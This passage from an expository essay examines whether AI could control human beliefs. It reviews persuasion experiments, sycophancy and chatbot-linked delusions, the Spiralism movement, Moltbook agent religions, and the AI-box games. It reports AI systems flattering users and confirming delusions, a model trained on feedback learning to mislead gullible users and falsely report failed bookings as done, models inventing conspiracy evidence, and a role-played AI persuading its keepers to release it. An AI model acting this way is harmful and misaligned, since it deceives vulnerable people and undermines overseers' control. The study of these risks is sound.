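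Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points, so at that rate an extra 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. This trend is a poor guide to a superintelligence, which would presumably differ from today's models in more than size.

Post-training made a larger difference. In post-training, developers train a model further to shape how it answers, after it has learned from a huge amount of text. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be about the same size.

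The researchers also built a system specifically for persuasion. One model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, picked one. This raised the effect of a small model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for models that companies had already trained heavily, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

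These methods mostly seem to have worked by adding information. Giving people facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. Differences in the number of factual claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among the models post-trained by their developers.

The extra facts were less reliable. About 81 percent of all claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that an AI with all the most persuasive features would move people by about 16 points, or 26 points if they began by disagreeing, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

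Lying doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of trying to produce 25 relevant facts in a few minutes, since a model that runs out of good facts can still write false claims that sound plausible.

Facts appear to persuade voters too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, in which AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. This is perhaps surprising, because most campaign contact fails in general elections, where party labels matter so much. But a conversation about a candidate gives a voter far more information than a leaflet can, and people may not vote the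 way they answer a survey.

### Many facts, or one person's weaknesses?

In the argument about superintelligence, the AI works out why someone believes what she does and uses that to change her mind. The AI systems in these experiments beat champion debaters, but they lost their entire lead when they had to write equally short messages at the same speed. If they had understood people better than the debaters did, they should have kept some of it. In the larger project, personal information added less than half a point. Premise 4 depends on AI being persuasive because it understands people better, and the experiments don't show this.

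The experiments do support premise 2. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Epistemic vigilance, the ability to spot false or unreliable claims, evidently works badly when people receive dozens of plausible claims within 15 minutes, which is a cognitive vulnerability.

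It is unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. People may give each claim a little weight, which would be reasonable if the claims were true. They may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a shortcut that anyone with enough arguments can exploit. Or a persuader who makes 37 claims may be more likely to hit on one that suits the listener, even without knowing anything about the listener.

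The tests of personalisation were fairly weak, however. The models were given a person's initial opinion, her reason for it and, in some versions, nine other details such as her age and party. A system given ten years of her messages might be much more persuasive. Even the models without this information could respond to what people told them during the conversation, so the experiments measured only the benefit of having the information in advance. Results elsewhere conflict. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

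Techniques from psychology also did surprisingly badly. Models that tried deep canvassing or appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing relies on exchanging personal stories, and an AI has none of its own, which may be why it is bad at the method. The comparison also measured opinions straight after the conversation, whereas the main attraction of deep canvassing was that its effects lasted for months.

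In 71 percent of the human conversations in the 2026 study, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. These more personal conversations were no more persuasive than the other human conversations, and the AI outperformed them by 6 points.

### A review that found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to conflict with the claim that AI is more persuasive than humans. It combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which could easily be due to chance. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be half a point.

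The review's search ended in May 2025, and some of the studies used models as old as GPT-3. Seven of its 12 comparisons involved a single written message, often of fewer than 200 words. A human with enough time can write 200 words well, so this format removes most of the advantage that AI has in a live conversation. We would expect AI and humans to be about equally persuasive under these conditions, as they were when Hackenburg and colleagues limited how much and how fast the AI could write.

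The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain, and an average near zero can hide differences between settings where AI did better than humans and settings where it did worse. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for the model, topic and format together, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. They warn that this finding may reflect chance patterns in the data, because the analysis used several explanatory factors for only 12 results, but it is consistent with the later experiments.

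### Donations, and opinions months later

Agreeing with a proposal costs nothing, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could get people to give money away. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

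Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. The AI was about three times as effective, but the difference was less than 15p. The same firm had earlier raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. It is much easier to persuade someone to give away most of an unexpected pound than £36 of her own money, and easier still than to persuade her to give her house to a spiritual leader.

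Most of the effect on opinions eventually disappeared. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 people again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining effect was probably real, but the humans' was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 after four or five months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

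In the 2025 project, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. So a single conversation can influence someone for a while, but it doesn't give the persuader lasting control over that person's beliefs. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment in which an AI talks to the same person every week for a year.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

People often hold policy opinions weakly, so experiments on conspiracy theories are more relevant to religious and ideological beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An AI then argued against their reasons in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes in total.

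Talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average in experiments with more than 2,000 people, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. Someone who had been 80 percent sure that the moon landing was a hoax would be about 64 percent sure afterward. The change was still there two months later. It was smaller among people who said the theory was central to how they saw the world, as we would expect if beliefs tied to a person's identity are harder to change.

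These results suggest that people who believe conspiracy theories do respond to evidence. Earlier attempts to persuade them may have failed because few people know enough about, say, the melting point of steel to answer a determined believer in a 9/11 plot. An AI can answer the particular reasons a person gives, which is a form of tailoring, but to the person's arguments rather than their fears or vanity.

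People don't seem to change their minds merely because they regard a machine as neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which 955 people argued with an AI that researchers introduced as either an AI or a human expert. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, explains that the label made no difference to how far beliefs changed.

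The original study may have measured belief in a flawed way. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that participants wrote out their evidence for the theory before they first rated how much they believed it. This may have made them temporarily surer, and the effect could have worn off by the second rating. If so, ratings should also have fallen among people who chatted about something else, but they hardly changed.

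### Talking people into them

An AI that can argue people out of a false belief may also be able to argue them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

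In the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size could be due to chance. The ordinary version promoted the theories about as readily and about as effectively. One participant began 49 percent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. His certainty rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation corrected the falsehoods.

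Truth had some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely to produce very large changes, moving 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for arguments in favour. Corrections also left people believing the theories less than they had at the start. But for good ethical reasons, the corrections came straight after the false claims, so we don't know how firmly people would have held the new beliefs after a month.

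Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but hardly changed how effective it was at arguing against them. Its effectiveness at promoting them fell partly because it sometimes refused to promote the theory, or began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. On political questions, inventing facts had not made the AI more persuasive. The results may differ because many true facts support each side of an ordinary policy debate, but few support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

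Under this instruction, the AI could still raise belief by about 4.6 points by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as in the leaflet about the new road. A system that is honest only in the narrow sense of never stating a falsehood could therefore still mislead people.

Newer models differed sharply in whether they promoted conspiracy theories when the researchers asked them to. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all did so, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. A model's capability is thus a poor guide to what it tends to do.

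The people in this study were undecided, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100. Changing their beliefs is easier than making a convinced sceptic believe in a conspiracy. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views and religiosity did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

After hearing arguments against a theory, many more people said they would publicly share a post against it. Arguments in favour had little effect on what people would share, even when they changed what people privately believed. A movement that relies on its members to recruit others would need them to promote its beliefs publicly as well as hold them.

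### Manipulative techniques

Most of these experiments didn't separate manipulation from fair argument. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate them in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one choice. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

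In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30 percent of its replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 9 percent when it was only given the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other. The instruction helped in some of the comparisons about money and health, but it didn't reliably make the model much more persuasive.

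People were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it spoke badly of some other group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it was.

An AI system with a goal may find ways to persuade people without being taught them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and others in which AI agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use. The experiment doesn't show that those tactics depended on a deep understanding of the people they steered.

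### Religious belief

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can convert someone to a religion, or out of one. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically, because researchers can't be sure of restoring a participant's lost faith, whereas they can correct a false claim about aircraft trails within minutes. Conversion also usually involves friends, rituals and a change in how someone lives, which a ten-minute chat can't provide.

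The nearest evidence concerns prejudices with religious roots. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some of them discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it, and their belief fell substantially. The researchers had expected these theories to be especially hard to debunk because they are centuries old and closely tied to religious and political identities. Argument can therefore weaken a belief even when it is tied to identity. But the result may not extend to religious belief itself, because people can give up a conspiracy theory without giving up their religion, church or friends.

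*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research by Joshua Jackson and others suggesting that exposure to robot preachers weakens people's religious commitment. If religious listeners look for sacrifices as signs of a speaker's sincerity, as Henrich's theory predicts, a robot can show them few such signs, since it can't fast, give up money or die for its beliefs.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots say to people who are already considering a change of religion. A simulated user told 20 models that he had belonged to one religion all his life and now felt drawn to another. The tests covered every pairing of 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, and another model rated how encouraging each answer was. A panel of human raters mostly agreed with that model's ratings on a small sample.

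No model actively urged anyone to convert, but none was neutral. On average, the models were more encouraging about joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh religions than about leaving them, and less encouraging about becoming an atheist, an agnostic or a Jehovah's Witness. Most of the models tended to encourage whatever change the user proposed, which may be sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic's models tended to discourage the proposed change. A slight bias could matter if millions of people asked such questions, but Israelsen and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not whether anyone would act on them.

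## Have chatbots already drawn people into delusions or new creeds?

Persuasion experiments usually last a few minutes and cover a topic the researchers chose. At home, some people talk to a chatbot alone for hours a day over several months, about anything they like. Doctors and journalists have described users who came to believe that they were prophets, that someone was stalking them, or that the chatbot itself had become conscious. No ethics committee would let a researcher try to produce such beliefs, but chatbots may already have done so.

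### What the conversations look like

The largest study of such conversations comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models classify and summarise 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read users' messages. Among other things, they looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality.

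In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, users claimed to be prophets, shamans or God, and Claude assured them that it was real and that they weren't crazy. The persecution conversations typically ran to 30 or 50 exchanges or more, and in both groups the claims became more elaborate as the conversations went on.

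Claude rarely invented the false belief. Most often, users asked about a belief they already had, Claude agreed, and they built on its agreement. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, the AI had an opinion to promote and won people over with dozens of factual claims.

A chatbot's agreement can persuade someone who doesn't know how readily it agrees. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5 percent chance that his neighbours are spying on him, and a chatbot says they are. If he assumes that it would confirm a true suspicion 90 percent of the time and a false one only 10 percent of the time, he should raise his estimate to about 32 percent. But if it would actually confirm a false suspicion 80 percent of the time, he should raise it only to about 6 percent. He can make this mistake even though he did what a careful person would do and checked his idea with a source that seems knowledgeable and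 has no obvious reason to lie.

### What press stories and case reports can show about cause

People often call the worst outcomes "AI psychosis". In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality, typically through delusions or hallucinations. As late as June 2026, Shah and Morrin wrote in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that most reports of AI psychosis had come from the news media.

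A newspaper story can show that something happened and, if the family shares the chat logs, what the chatbot wrote. But editors choose striking stories, so we can't tell from the number of stories how common such cases are. Reporters also rarely have the person's full medical history, which matters because psychosis existed long before chatbots and often begins in early adulthood.

Doctors do know their patients' histories, and their case reports differ on whether the delusion or the chatbot use came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks of treatment with little improvement, his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot can't have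 caused his belief in the mission, but it may have made him harder to treat.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months before she became delusional. The chatbot told her that a peer she liked felt the same way, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She then arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her delusions resemble the conversations closely enough to suggest that the chatbot supplied some of their content. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and either can cause confusion and hallucinations on its own.

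Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties who had a drug-induced manic episode. A chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. So even when something else caused the illness, a chatbot can do harm by agreeing with the person and keeping them from seeing a doctor.

We can't tell from a single case whether the patient would have become ill anyway. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. For comparison, they also found 17 patients with psychotic disorders who used AI harmlessly, such as for recipes, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot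 use.

The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Sixteen of the patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that personal vulnerability, heavy use and a sycophantic chatbot combine to produce delusional thinking, which would fit these figures.

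Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Another possible reason is that doctors ask new patients more about their daily lives, including chatbot use, than they ask patients they have treated for years. The study relied on doctors' notes, so it probably missed some cases.

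Most of the recorded cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became notorious for flattery. This timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o was less safe than other models. The period after its release was longer than the period before, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so we would expect more cases after the release even if every model had been equally safe.

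### How common is it?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* pairs this estimate with the company's claim of 800 million weekly users, which would mean about 560,000 people a week.

OpenAI's figure includes everyone who showed the signs, even people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it doesn't estimate how many people the chatbot has made ill. Any very large group will include some people with psychosis. The company also warns that software searching for something rare will raise many false alarms. For instance, if five users in 10,000 showed the signs and the software wrongly flagged another two, the count would be seven.

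Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of people, and judged both what the AI did and how the user seemed. The table compares the main estimates.

| What the researchers counted | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in one week with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 7 |
| Claude conversations in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up | 7.6 |
| Claude conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 4.8 |
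| Vanderbilt mental health patients whose chatbot use worsened a psychosis | 1.3 |

Bergson and colleagues' figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in a week, whether or not the chatbot had any effect on them. Because the two measure different things, any similarity is a coincidence, though Bergson and colleagues say that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's.

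The third row is the most relevant to our question. Some of these users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and some acted on their new beliefs by ending relationships, confronting supposed conspirators or moving home. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. But the study could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so we don't know how long the beliefs lasted. It may also have missed people who changed their minds without saying so.

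One of Anthropic's own models did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly loose test on a scale with only four levels. Unless the ratings are badly wrong, severe cases are rare. But at the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases a day in which it confirmed a delusion or made something up.

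### How approval produces sycophancy

A company can make a chatbot sycophantic without meaning to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

After a model has learned from examples of good answers, OpenAI has it write replies to prompts. A set of reward signals scores each reply for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like it. The company then repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

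Suppose that people send a chatbot their poems, and that 60 percent of them approve of a frank reply but 70 percent approve of a flattering one. If the model is trained on these ratings, each round pushes it slightly towards flattery, and over many rounds it becomes more and more flattering. No person or machine has to decide to mislead the poets for this to happen, because the score used in training doesn't include whether the poems are any good.

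Other signals can correct for this, and OpenAI believes its main reward signal had held sycophancy in check until the new changes weakened it. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

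OpenAI had tested the update, but not for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI relied on their response when it decided to release the update. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured much the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it. We can't be sure how much of the flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past chats.

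Sharma and colleagues later confirmed that users reward this kind of reply. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with the potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. But users gave lower ratings when they had sent someone a message Claude had written and then regretted it. So user ratings may encourage harms that people don't notice, even though they seem to discourage the ones people do.

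Training may not make the problem worse at every company. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, in this case for being helpful, honest and harmless. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to difficult prompts, the share of harmful replies changed little. Developers can also reduce the problem if they look for it. On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI rated a later version of GPT-5 as behaving properly 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version.

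### A model that learned whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on approval would learn to treat some people differently, rather than flatter everyone. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely, and had other AI models play the users and give the ratings.

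In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs, violence or theft. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few, whom the researchers called "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Each user came with a short description, which for gameable users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist.

When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits and kept giving everyone else proper advice. We should expect this from the scoring, because no single way of talking would please both kinds of user. The researchers got the same result when the descriptions no longer said that anyone was gullible, so the model could evidently use other clues.

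Standard tests of sycophancy mostly missed the change, because a model that misbehaves with one person in fifty can still have a normal average score. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on such tests but hardly reduced the harmful advice.

In another setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had a second AI remove bad conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

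When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, that reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer, so these justifications may not be evidence of human-like self-deception.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward bad advice, and marked them in ways a model could detect. Real people may be harder to tell apart, and developers don't normally train a model on approval alone. Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cite concurrent work by Wen and others, in which models trained on the judgements of human raters came to mislead those raters about whether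 answers were correct.

Sharma and colleagues found that users in real conversations sometimes reward replies that distort their beliefs, and that conversations with vulnerable users are more likely to contain such replies. This is consistent with a model targeting vulnerable people, but they may also just ask for reassurance more often, in which case a model that agreed with everyone would produce the same pattern.

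### The Spiral personas

Some users went beyond private delusions and joined something like a religious movement. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez (2025) searched through hundreds of Reddit accounts and described users who said they had "awakened" a conscious being inside ChatGPT. They usually gave it a name and often described it as a lover, friend or brother. Before long they posted about little else, and the AI wrote most of the posts.

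The awakened characters had similar interests, although their users did not. They wrote about spirals, recursion, consciousness and a sacred "Flame", and gave their users titles such as "Flamebearer". Lopez calls the resulting creed Spiralism. Its followers published manifestos, some of them meant for the training data of future models. They also shared "seeds", prompts designed to awaken the same kind of character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked.

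The movement grew suddenly at the start of April 2025, so the update that OpenAI released and withdrew later that month can't have started it. Lopez suspects an update from 27 March. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, and the movement cooled in August when OpenAI retired that model. Users mourned the model as if a friend had died, and campaigned until OpenAI brought it back a few days later.

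People did more to create Spiralism than its followers might admit. In the few full transcripts that Lopez found, users had often begun with a seed they had come across, so they had asked for the awakening that followed. They also chose what to post, and they copied and pasted messages between chatbots. The few characters that opposed Spiralism seemed only to reflect their users' opinions.

But users don't seem to have invented the themes. Lopez notes that some of them were upset to find that strangers had "stolen" the insights they thought they had reached with their own AI. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts to make an idea spread better among other AI systems. The resulting prompts tended to use the same vocabulary of consciousness, resonance, mirrors and echoes, largely regardless of the idea they were meant to spread.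 Language models may therefore associate these themes with spreading a belief. However, the experiment came after a year of Spiralist posts, so some of the models may have learned the vocabulary from the movement.

It is harder to establish whether users believed any of it. One reader objected that Lopez had described Spiralism as a strange kind of self-copying text and had hardly discussed what its followers thought. The reader argued that Christianity would look just as odd if it were described without mentioning that Christians think it is true, and that posting the AI's messages is an understandable act of kindness if people sincerely believe a conscious being is trapped in a machine. Lopez replied that most followers seemed to take Spiralism at least somewhat seriously, and that the AI had also inflated their sense of their own importance.

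She inferred this from their posts and did not interview them systematically. She was also looking for such accounts, so we can't estimate from her post what share of ChatGPT users they represent. According to her, psychosis was the exception, and the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an existing interest in mysticism. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the comparison with parasites has mostly been used to describe, and considers what it would predict.

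Unification Church recruits usually made a friend in the group before they accepted its teaching. Many Spiralists seem to have similarly become close to a chatbot before adopting their beliefs. Unlike a human missionary, a chatbot can be available at any hour and keep talking to a recruit indefinitely. But the company can suddenly end the friendship by withdrawing the chatbot, and some users left after the AI told them an obvious lie.

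### The church of the crustaceans

In early 2026, a religion appeared whose members were AI systems. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for their owners, such as writing code. The site opened in late January. Only agents could post, but humans could watch.

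Within days, some of the agents were preaching Crustafarianism. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) lists its five tenets, its doctrine that consciousness is a kind of moulting, and its hope of an afterlife through backups of an agent's memory file. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found sermons, testimonials, doctrinal disputes and phrases such as "eternal prompt, amen".

The church was tiny, with 51 subscribers and 153 posts on a site where *Agents in the Wild* counted 27,269 agents and roughly 137,000 posts. Other religious groups formed too, but many of the largest topics were more mundane, such as greetings from new members and commands for creating digital tokens.

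It is also unclear how much of the religious language came from the agents themselves. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files specifying an agent's personality, its beliefs and what it should post about, and that some owners specify much more than others. An agent that preaches about the sacred shell may be following its owner's instructions, or it may be continuing a joke in the style of the posts above it, since its training data contain plenty of scripture and parody. *Let There Be Claws* leaves open whether the religious language came from such prompts, from the agents' influence on each other, or from both.

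We can't settle whether the agents believed it without settling whether language models have beliefs. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested behaviour instead. They told one of six agents working on a programming project to spread an idea, and counted another agent as converted only if it argued for the idea in the notes it kept for its own later use. Some ideas spread. One group of agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 interrupted their coding to plan a project to protect whales from noise.

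Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. The researchers had also refined the messages over many rounds to make them spread, so the experiment shows what is possible among AI agents more than what they do on their own. Posts and subscriptions by agents also can't show that any person has adopted a religion that worships a crustacean.

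### Exploiting a weakness without understanding it

Training on approval can lead a chatbot to exploit people's psychology without any theory of how people think, much as flowers came to attract bees because plants that attracted more bees left more offspring. In this way, GPT-4o exploited people's enjoyment of agreement, and the small model in Williams and colleagues' experiment singled out gullible users.

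The model could tell gullible people from independent ones just by linking certain clues to certain rewards. Perhaps that is already a kind of understanding. Premise 3, that a superintelligence would understand our weaknesses, may well be true, but an AI system can exploit some of them without understanding them, as Ginis and Klein argue about recommendation systems.

A sycophantic chatbot mostly strengthens the beliefs each user brings to it, and can't easily choose what those beliefs are. For example, it may make a man who suspects his neighbours more suspicious of them, or a woman who thinks she is a prophet more certain of it. Premise 4 requires a system that could make people believe whatever suited it. Spiralism comes closest to an exception, since people with different interests ended up promoting the same ideas. But many of them were already drawn to mysticism, and there is no good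 evidence that any system chose those ideas for its own gain.

The known cases are also a very small share of all chatbot use, and many of the people involved were ill, isolated or already inclined towards the belief. This is strong evidence against the idea that today's chatbots can convert just anyone. It is less reassuring if an AI needs only a few thousand devoted helpers, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can reach many vulnerable people, and some people in Sharma and colleagues' study had already begun to act on their beliefs.

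## Would a better understanding of people give control over their beliefs?

Today's chatbots mostly strengthen beliefs that users already have. If a superintelligence understood people (premise 3), it might also be able to choose what they came to believe (premise 4). Nobody can test this directly because no such system exists, so both sides argue largely from comparisons.

### Was Hitler a lower bound?

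The *Superintelligence FAQ* compares a superintelligence with Hitler, who used his oratory and his understanding of people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent. Scott Alexander calls Hitler a possible lower bound on how bad superintelligent persuaders could be. Alexander asks why we should expect a superintelligence, which would be much more skilled than any human, to be less successful.

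This assumes that Hitler's success is a good measure of his skill, but the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in May 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932, and his persuasiveness surely didn't grow by as much. He was already a practised speaker in 1928 and had been giving much the same speeches for years. The biggest change was in Germany itself, where about six million people were out of work by early 1932. The Depression doesn't explain the whole rise, because the party had also become better organised.

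Even in July 1932, most voters chose other parties. Hitler became chancellor six months later because a few conservative politicians, who expected to control him, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. He then conquered most of the continent by military force. Nazi schooling and radio had the most effect in places where anti-Semitism was already common.

Another problem is that we mostly remember the demagogues who succeeded. Suppose that 200 equally gifted agitators were active in Europe in the 1920s, and only one lived in a country that was ready for him. We would read about him in history books and might conclude that such a gift is enough to win power, even though 199 people with the same gift failed.

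So a superintelligence at least as skilled as Hitler wouldn't necessarily match his success. But it might depend less on luck than he did. It could watch many countries at once and wait for a crisis in any of them, whereas a human agitator usually has one country and one career. It could also speak to each person separately, while Hitler gave the same speech to everyone in the hall. And Hindenburg's decision shows that someone can sometimes gain power by persuading very few people.

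Alexander also mentions the possibility that a superintelligence could discover a pattern of sounds that hypnotizes anyone who hears it, though he admits this sounds silly. In a slightly similar case, flashing lights in a Pokémon cartoon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997 with seizures and other symptoms. But the lights didn't make the children believe anything in particular, and there is no evidence that a signal could.

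### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to test the idea with a role-playing game. People often told him that an AI would be safe on a sealed computer if it could only exchange text messages with its keepers. He thought that an AI much smarter than a human would persuade them to release it. In March 2002 he played the AI against a gatekeeper who was sure he would never let it out. They talked in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could keep refusing, and would receive $10 if he held out, but he let the AI out. In July Yudkowsky beat a second gatekeeper, with $20 at stake.

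The players agreed to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason was that critics who read the conversation would say it wouldn't have convinced them. He may be right about the critics, but the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether his method would work on a real guard. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he says only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

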